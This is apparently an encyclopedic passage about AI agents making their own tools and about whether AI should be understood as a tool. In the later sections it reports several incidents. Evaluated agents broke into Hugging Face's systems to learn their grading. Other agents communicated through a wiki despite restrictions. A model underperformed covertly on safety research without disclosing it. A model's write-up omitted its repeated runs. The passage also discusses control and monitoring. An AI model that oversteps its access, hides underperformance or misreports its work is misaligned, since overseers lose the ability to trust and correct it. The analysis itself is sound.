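Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the 16 months, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Downloads measure what people install and are less certain evidence of what agents do. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures also leave out the ready-made connections in popular chatbots. About two thirds of the tools were for software development and other computing work, so the study describes programmers' agents better than other agents.

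Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped write the servers, such as a code change crediting an AI assistant as co-author. Such signs appeared within the first month for 28% of servers, which held 36% of the tools. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses AI help that left no label. But one labelled change was enough for a server to count as AI-assisted, so the figures include tools that a person designed and mostly wrote.

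### Writing a missing tool

Stein points out that counting published tools will become less informative if agents write their own as they need them. The idea of agents writing their own tools dates from at least 2023, when several research groups built systems that wrote functions and stored them for later. One of these, Voyager, played the video game Minecraft and saved each working program as a reusable skill.

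In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether making tools helps an agent repair software. Their agent starts with only a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Its instructions allow it to write scripts to use as tools, and after every step it receives a message asking whether a new tool would help. In one case, the agent wrote an editing tool that reports whether a change was made. The standard editing command gives no warning when it can't find the text to replace, so an agent may wrongly assume it has fixed the file. In another case, the agent wrote a tool to display library catalogue records stored in a specialised format so that it could read them.

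Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, ran a similar comparison with newer models on office work. They used 174 tasks set in a simulated software company and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Agents in one condition had only a shell. Agents in another also had a folder that persisted between tasks, and instructions to fill it with reusable tools.

| Tasks | Model | Shell only | Shell and self-made tools |
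|---|---|---|---|
| 500 software repairs (share solved) | GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| Simulated company (average score) | GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Banking, consulting and law (average score) | GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 45.9% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 46.9% |

Making tools helped a little with the repairs and made no detectable difference to the office work. Xia and colleagues found a larger effect in a smaller test, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 31 of 50 problems without making tools and 38 with them. When they removed the message after each step, the agent solved only 32, although it still made nearly as many tools. The message also prompts the agent to review its progress, which may help whether or not it leads to a tool, but the researchers did not test a review without toolmaking. Toolmaking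 seriously distracted the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, which often got stuck in a loop. It solved 22 of the 50 problems without toolmaking and seven with it.

These comparisons probably understate the value of making tools, because an agent with a shell can already write a short program, run it once and discard it. Mak and colleagues mainly tested whether saving such programs helps. They also tested agents that had a fixed catalogue of tools instead of a shell. Agents with only a shell scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher than these in the simulated company and 5 to 7 points higher on the professional tasks. Some of this advantage must come from the many existing programs that a shell can run, but some comes from being able to write whatever is missing.

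Tools that AI agents make for themselves can improve their answers, but can also mislead them. *ToolSmith* (2026) describes agents that answer questions about pictures by searching the web. One question was about a donation by the businessman Reed Hastings. The basic agent searched before identifying Hastings in the picture and credited the donation to someone else. An agent with a generated tool identified him first and found the right answer. But a few of the generated tools returned wrong information, and agents sometimes chose it over a correct result they already had.

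For this reason, some researchers test the tool separately from the agent that made it. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) checks whether a tool runs, takes the right inputs and passes a set of tests. It then gives each tool to the same second model and compares how many tasks that model solves with the new tool and with a reference version.

### Larger inventions

Agents do much worse when they have to build another agent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models received a description of an agent and had to build it from scratch. Their 50 attempts averaged 11.2 points out of 100, and 20 scored zero. The three attempts that scored above 50 all produced agents for proving theorems or repairing code.

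The research group Epoch AI gave AI models the harder problem of inventing a new way to train AI. Developers use training methods to make AI systems, so the test bears on whether AI can improve the means of producing AI, although a training method is not a tool in the sense that a script or a hook is. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to find a better way to improve a language model that had already had its main training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

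On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and for the same running time it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score, and Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats.

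The group also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method during training. Neither matched the human method's result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble partly with carrying out an idea, like the children who had seen a finished hook but could not make one. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

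### Designing physical tools

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got rewards only for staying hidden, and seekers only for finding them. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The agents used and arranged objects they found but did not reshape them.

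More recent systems design the object too. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RobotSmith*, use two copies of a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text. One proposes a tool, and the other criticises pictures of it until it has no more objections. A search program then adjusts the tool's dimensions and the robot's movements together by trying them in a physics simulator. Across nine simulated tasks, including cutting dough and filling a bottle, the robot succeeded this often:

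| Tool | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Closest match from a library of existing designs | 11.1% |
| Shape from a general 3D generator | 21.4% |
| RobotSmith's design | 50.0% |

The library did poorly partly because its tools suit human hands. A robot arm has trouble flattening dough with a rolling pin, so the system designed a flat board with a handle instead. A tool's affordances depend on its user, whether robot or monkey. Lin and colleagues also printed some of the tools and used them on a real robot to make a pancake.

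In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model improve its tool designs over several rounds, keeping the best each time. One of their 12 simulated tasks, getting a cube out of a confined space, was inspired by New Caledonian crows. The system's tools did better than tools that the same kind of model made from people's written descriptions. But only three people took part, they had five minutes for each description, and their designs were not refined over further rounds.

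*Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs tools without a language model or any examples of tools. It starts with a handle and a few kinds of rectangular block. It joins blocks into a tool, works out the best way to move the tool in a simulator, and records how far the tool gets through the stages of the task. For turning a bolt, the stages might be approaching the bolt, touching it and rotating it. The system can't test a half-built tool, so it estimates how well it could turn out from the finished tools that began the same way, and builds more tools from the most promising partial designs.

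| Task | Possible structures | Structures tried up to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep two balls into a dustpan | 1,296,198 | 10,142 |
| Turn a bolt | 1,296,198 | 12,263 |
| Scoop up two floating balls | 55,784,462 | 11,363 |
| Hammer in one nail and pull out another | 30,389,168 | 10,320 |

The first 9,800 structures in each row were random trials, which the system used to learn how hard each stage was. It then needed between 342 and 2,463 more. For the bolt, purely random search took a median of 766,123 structures. The system then refined the shapes of some successful tools. In one wrench-like design, it narrowed the gap between the jaws and the bolt from 1.07 to 0.49 mm at the inner end but left more room at the opening, where the bolt enters. Chen and colleagues printed the best tools and fixed them to a robot arm, which completed all four tasks.

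### How this compares with animal tool use

In physical tool use, a robot has come closest to the animal experiments in selecting a tool. Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, started with a robot that could pull in a puck with a toy hockey stick. They took the stick away and offered seven other objects, including a selfie stick, a walking cane and two crowbars. The system makes virtual copies of the hockey stick, changing one feature at a time, such as its length or blade angle. Like the model that plays Virtual Tools, it runs simulated trials to find out what matters. It then looks for an object whose important features fall within the range that worked.

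The researchers gave the system as many guesses as there were suitable objects. It found 90% of the suitable objects for pulling, 40% for scooping sweets from a bowl and 67% for a four-legged robot to stand on. GPT-5.2, given only a picture, found 20% of the objects for pulling and none for the other two tasks. Systems that relied on pictures tended to choose objects that looked right but were too heavy, such as the crowbars. Akbulut's robot lifted an object and measured its weight from the strain on its joints, much as the capuchins at Boa Vista had to move the artificial stones to find the heavy one. A model choosing a software tool usually has only a written description of it.

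The gap is wider in control. The robot arm in Chen and colleagues' demonstration replayed movements recorded in the simulator, so it could not respond if a ball rolled off course. A carrion crow that loses a pellet gets the stick behind it again in a fraction of a second. Many other robots do use cameras or touch to correct their movements, but these results don't show that a robot can control a tool of its own design as well as a crow controls a stick. A language model usually corrects itself between actions, after a tool returns its result. In Mak and colleagues' simulated company, agents with only a shell tried the same basic command again after 76% of failed commands.

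An AI system wastes much less than an animal does when it makes a bad tool. A crow that miscuts a *Pandanus* leaf has wasted that part of the leaf, while an agent can rewrite a faulty script or discard ten thousand bad wrenches in simulation. The four crows that made compound tools needed no more than ten failed attempts to join the pieces, but they had handled sticks before, whereas Chen's system began with no experience of any tool. People also defined the stages of each task for the robot, chose the blocks, printed the tool and attached it to the arm. A crow finds its own stem and notices when the hook doesn't work.

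The tools an agent saves are files, so they don't break or get lost between jobs as physical tools can. Agents still don't reuse many of them. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program in 85% of its computer tasks. One program combined a folder of images into a single picture so that the agent could look through them all at once. But the agent ran only 192 of its 776 saved programs more than once. In Mak and colleagues' experiment, which encouraged reuse, agents used 42 of their 75 tools in later tasks.

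An agent can also pass on a file and still keep it, unlike a chimpanzee that gives away its probe. In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), which tested agents on quantum simulations, two models that started without a library wrote new tools in about 30% of their rounds of work. When the agents received a library written by a stronger model, Opus 4.6, they hardly needed to edit its tools. Copying a file also avoids the loss that imperfect copying causes in Henrich's model of cultural evolution. But the copy also keeps any errors, so a library improves only if somebody checks what goes into it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that adding unchecked tools can make an agent less reliable.

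## Whether AI systems should be understood as tools

An AI agent uses tools such as calculators and web browsers, and the person who gave the agent its job may think of the agent itself as a tool. People who disagree about whether AI is a tool are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether it meets a definition of a tool, whether calling it a tool helps explain what it does, or whether people should build and govern it as one. The answers can differ, as they do for a guard dog, which does the job of a burglar alarm. Its owner still has to understand it as a dog, and may have to pay if it bites a visitor.

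### Whether AI meets a definition

The standard definition from animal research is little help in deciding whether AI systems are tools. It requires direct manipulation, which would exclude most AI systems, but this is weak evidence that they aren't tools because the same requirement excludes rifles. The definition also includes living organisms, such as the infant macaque used as a shield, so an AI system could have aims of its own, as the infant does, and still be a tool.

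The wider definition of tool use, which doesn't require direct manipulation, fits much everyday use of AI. When someone asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, the person is the user, the chatbot is the tool and the letter is the target. The definition fits less well as the user hands over more of the job, because the user also gives up more of the control that St. Amant and Horton took as the test. For example, a person who tells an agent to arrange a holiday has not directed it to any particular airline or price.

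The personal agents of 2026 go further. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and can do so proactively. It helps to ask separately who sets the goal, who chooses the steps and who carries them out:

| Device or system | Sets the goal | Chooses the steps | Carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
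| Hammer | Person | Person | Person, with the hammer |
| Route planner | Person | Software | Person |
| Agent told to book a flight | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Personal agent acting proactively | Person in general terms, agent in detail | Agent | Agent |

All four can be tools under the wider definition, because a person uses each of them for some purpose. But with each successive example, the word "tool" is less useful for predicting what will happen next.

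Aristotle's concept of a tool included things that choose their own steps. In Book I of the *Politics*, he divided tools into living and lifeless ones. For a ship's helmsman, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout is a living one, who notices a rock and shouts without being told where to look. Aristotle also imagined lifeless tools that could do this kind of work. He wrote that if shuttles wove cloth by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves.

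Aristotle used the idea of a living tool to defend slavery, but his defence fails because a person whom others use as a tool is never only a tool. A ship's lookout, one of his examples, serves the helmsman's purpose but can also see, feel fear and form his own view of a danger. Whether AI has anything comparable is a separate question, but the distinction between being used as a tool and being only a tool still applies to it. People clearly use AI systems as tools, but anyone who says that AI is only a tool is also claiming that nothing else about it matters for explaining or governing it.

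### The case for the tool view

The fullest defence of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people and institutions will decide how. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

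Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument concerns power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today can alter the planet's climate because they have knowledge and technology that people in the Stone Age lacked, although the two are biologically almost the same. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to charts that place humans on a scale of intelligence between chimpanzees and future machines. They think the useful comparison is between AI alone and people using AI, and they doubt that AI alone will be meaningfully more capable in most areas.

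This fits human history, in which people with much the same brains became far more powerful by improving their tools. But it depends on the person adding something to what the AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Their argument holds only if most important work is unlike chess.

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, the philosopher David Holtgrave defends the tool view while allowing that agency can be defined so that it covers AI. He asks whether this gives a better explanation when a human agent is also involved. His example is a painter who buys a painting robot. At first the robot often botches the job or produces something unexpected, but with practice the painter learns which instructions lead to which results. A stranger watching them work sees two agents, with the robot doing most of the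 painting, while the painter sees a device like a brush and attributes any flaw in the picture to using it badly.

Holtgrave concludes that people call AI an agent mainly where they lack practical knowledge of it. This knowledge need not include how the AI works internally, since photographers learn what a camera will do without studying its physics. The result also need not be the same every time, since a person who throws dice intends a random result and is still the only agent.

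Holtgrave is right that surprise is poor evidence of agency, but predictability is also poor evidence against it. A conductor may know exactly how a violinist will play a passage, and the violinist is still an agent. Holtgrave comes close to accepting this when he discusses what makes something a tool. Following Martin Heidegger, he says that a hammer is a tool because of its place among other things with a purpose: hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for building walls. AI can have such a place too, such as when it supplies a diagnosis that doctors need to choose a treatment. But so can a labourer on a building site, and Holtgrave grants that the labourer may be both an agent and a tool. If so, showing that AI is a tool doesn't show that it is not an agent.

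Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that people should see AI as an advanced tool they use to pursue their own goals. On this account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, monitors its own conduct and reflects on it, and current machines can't do these things. Margaryan also rejects the popular description of AI as a collaborator, because both partners in a collaboration must be able to bear moral responsibility.

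That last point is persuasive, but the list of abilities has become harder to rely on because agents now plan long tasks, check their results and change course. One can reply that this isn't real forethought or reflection, but then the argument rests on a view about minds rather than on what machines observably do. Margaryan's claim that AI should serve human purposes is a recommendation, and a sensible one whether or not AI is an agent.

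### Agents and environments

Margaryan was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He argued that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself.

Harari's claim about inventing ideas received strong support in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof came out of work with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided much of the approach, but in an account that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". No earlier mathematical instrument could have outpaced its user in this sense. A telescope shows an astronomer things nobody has seen, but it doesn't work out what they mean.

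Still, a person had chosen the problem and wanted the answer. Harari's statement doesn't distinguish inventing an idea from deciding what to pursue, and the proof is evidence only of the first. The proof counts against the view that AI merely speeds up steps its user already knows how to take, but not against Margaryan's view that the goals should come from people.

The writer L. M. Sacasas has another objection to the tool view, which is that AI is an environment. A hammer affects no one once a carpenter puts it down, but it is much harder to avoid a system that sorts job applications, answers customers' letters and writes much of what people read. Even a simple program can affect people who never use it. Route planners, for example, direct so many drivers that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, and this also affects drivers who don't use them. This is a good reason not to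 judge AI only by what it does for its users, though roads and electricity also affect people who don't use them, and they are still things that people build and regulate.

The tool view fits least well when AI systems do something nobody wanted. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) adds that other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository.

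Holtgrave could answer that OpenAI lacked practical knowledge of what it was using, and this seems true. But the best way to predict where the agents would go next would be to ask what they were trying to find out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This approach adds nothing for a toaster, because a wiring diagram explains its faults better. Nobody, including the people who built them, has a comparably useful diagram of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

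OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when coding work was framed as safety research and about 16% when matched work was framed as capabilities research. The model did not say that it was doing worse on the safety work. A saw, by contrast, cuts equally well whatever the carpenter means to build. OpenAI found that the lower completion rate was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but it did not find the exact cause.

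None of this requires AI to be conscious or to have purposes in Margaryan's full sense. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, warns that the words people use for computer systems distort how they understand those systems, and sees this distortion in both fears of rogue synthetic minds and utopian promises. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the word "tool", which suggests something that stays where its owner left it.

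### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by naming two areas in which they predicted AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated aids. The areas were forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that in both areas much of the error comes from chance and can't be removed, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

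These predictions matter to the tool view because if AI is not much more capable than people who have its help, controlling it is a manageable problem. An AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would be much harder to control.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the programs' scores against the professionals, where zero would be a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

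| Season | Programs' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that either team was better, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual program. AFP reported that in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

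So the exact prediction has survived, because a tie is not a meaningful lead, but it may not survive for long. If people are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, the programs' scores should level off about where they are now. Otherwise, the programs will keep improving and overtake people. One more year of results should make it much clearer which is happening. Metaculus also asks about more than geopolitics, and its professionals were not using the best AI forecasts as an aid. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about how the programs compare with professionals who do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that it is still unclear how well AI does on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

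The evidence on persuasion is more awkward for them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of them, a participant rated a policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a prize of £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the conversations moved opinion by these amounts:

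| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human slowness seems to account for most of the difference in written persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need fast calculation or reactions.

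In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for that charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This comes closer to the exact prediction but does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. A real test would involve an act that the person has good reason to refuse, such as handing over a password, but researchers can't ethically let people come to serious harm that way. The effects also faded. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the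 effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The prediction about self-interest is therefore untested, but the reasoning behind it is now weaker, because the debaters were far less persuasive than it is possible to be in a text conversation.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that people control AI from outside, with audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. They put less faith in alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. In 2025 they said keeping AI under control would require no technical breakthroughs.

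Critics disputed this from the start. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the essay's claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. A forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong", though its author thinks some of the policy advice may be right for other reasons.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They say that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research. They still prefer to put extra effort into control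 rather than alignment. They also point out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and that the misconduct became public before it had done serious harm, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation of gradual change.

This claim is more modest than "a tool that we can remain in control of" first suggested. A company that leaves a chainsaw running has been negligent, but it doesn't need new research to switch the chainsaw off. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds another condition, that the framework is correct unless the pattern breaks in the future, for example because AI starts to improve itself.

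### Building AI to be a tool

Some people who doubt that AI will remain a tool by itself think developers should design it to be one. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the last step of a program:

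1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time.
2. A tool then explains the result to the user, along with the alternatives. An agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate these steps and leave out the execution. The resulting system would have no wants of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone.

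Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied the same year that Google Maps was a misleading example. People broadly agree on what makes a good route and can see all of it on a screen. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps and side effects, and the software would have to select which of them to mention. To do that well, it would need a model of what people care about, and giving a machine such a model is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

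The experiments on persuasion strengthen this objection. The AI could only write text, so it was close to a tool by Karnofsky's standard, yet it changed what people thought and what they did with their money. Unlike a route planner, it was instructed to persuade. But the people it talked to largely could not tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, and a user who reads a summary of a long plan is in a similar position.

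The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen objects to tool AI on other grounds. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument depends on the time a person takes to approve each action. Suppose an AI takes 8 minutes to prepare an order and a person takes 2 minutes to check it (the numbers are invented). The AI then gets faster, but the person doesn't:

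| Speed of the AI | Time with the check | Time without it | Share of time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 min | 8 min | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 min | 0.8 min | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 min | 0.08 min | 96% |

As long as the check remains, the job will take at least 2 minutes, however fast the AI becomes. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves. The person may also stop being useful. In chess tournaments for teams of people and programs, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

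The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can act, for example by choosing which examples to study, running an experiment or looking something up. Branwen offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose only to answer, and it then performs exactly like a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which real systems may not have. In the software repair tests, for instance, toolmaking distracted the weakest model. The proof also compares only performance on the task, and a user may care just as much about what the system does while completing it.

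Branwen's essay has, however, been a good forecast of what people would want. Tools that let an agent act, rather than read or analyse, now make up most downloads of published agent tools. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Branwen that a person who has to approve every action will either start approving without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. But they drew a different conclusion, expecting the market to favour control because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That may hold for an airline or a bank, which pays for its own errors. It held less well for OpenAI's evaluations, where the break-in was to another company's systems.

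*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) also rejects the idea that AI has an inner logic that leads to full automation. It argues that AI, like any technology, can develop in different directions, and that researchers have put too little work into systems that strengthen people and teams. This is a useful correction to Branwen's title, since tool AIs don't want anything and the pressure comes from buyers and sellers. But the possibility of an alternative doesn't remove that pressure, so somebody has to pay for the alternative or require it.

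The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a requirement in 2025. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he defines tool AI by what a system combines. The features that matter are autonomy, generality and high capability:

| Features | Example | Aguirre's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| One | A program that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Least problematic |
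| Two | A highly capable general system that only answers questions | More useful and riskier, so it needs careful management |
| All three in full | An AI that could replace people at most work | Do not build it for now |

This improves on Karnofsky's definition, since a system that only gives answers doesn't automatically count as harmless. Aguirre also says that a tool can be dangerous, comparing tool AI to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger.

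In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre asks for a guarantee of human control to the extent that a system acts by itself. The guarantee would include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, which engineers already provide for other dangerous machines. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch a system off. AI's progress in mathematics makes long proofs much easier to get, but it doesn't make it easier to state precisely what has to be proved, and "under meaningful human control" is far vaguer than a mathematical conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis.

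Aguirre admits that his proposal has drawbacks, including slower progress against disease. He thinks the world can wait, since the benefits of more powerful AI will still be there once people know how to build it safely, but people who are ill now might disagree.

His plan would also be harder to carry out now than when he wrote it. He thought tool AI was probably manageable as long as it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. Models have since become much more capable, and companies sell them as general-purpose agents. A limit on combining the three features would now mean withdrawing or restricting products that millions of people have. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits because restricting who may build powerful AI concentrates it in a few hands, which they consider one of the main dangers if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

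### Who is responsible

Even if AI is a tool, its user isn't necessarily responsible for everything it does. Holtgrave's painter is responsible for the robot's brushstrokes because the painter has mastered the robot and decides what to do with it. Few users of AI have such mastery. Suppose a personal agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day. The user connected a bank account and gave a vague instruction. The company trained the agent, decided what it could do without asking, and advertised it as reliable. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle how to divide the loss between them, just as calling a car a tool doesn't settle who is responsible when its brakes fail.

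Calling an AI system an agent doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm it causes either. Employers often have to pay for damage that their employees cause at work, even though employees make their own decisions. People can therefore accept that AI systems act in ways their makers did not choose and still hold the makers responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, think that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers should make this clear.

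Pope Leo XIV holds that AI is a valuable tool but never a neutral one. One reason to agree is that the makers of an AI system decide much of what it will do before anyone uses it. A hammer works the same way for either side in an election. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company behind a persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for, and could influence the result even if both sides had equal access.

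In October 2026, Leo told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so legal personhood doesn't require a mind. But a court can order a company to pay compensation from its assets, and can sometimes punish its directors. If an AI system with legal personhood but no money harmed someone, the people responsible could shift the blame to the system, and the victim would get no compensation from it.

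The warning is strongest as an argument about liability. It does not rule out that an AI could have interests that deserve protection, just as an owner's liability for a dog bite doesn't show that the dog can't suffer. A law could protect an AI system from some kinds of treatment and still make its developer pay for the damage it does.
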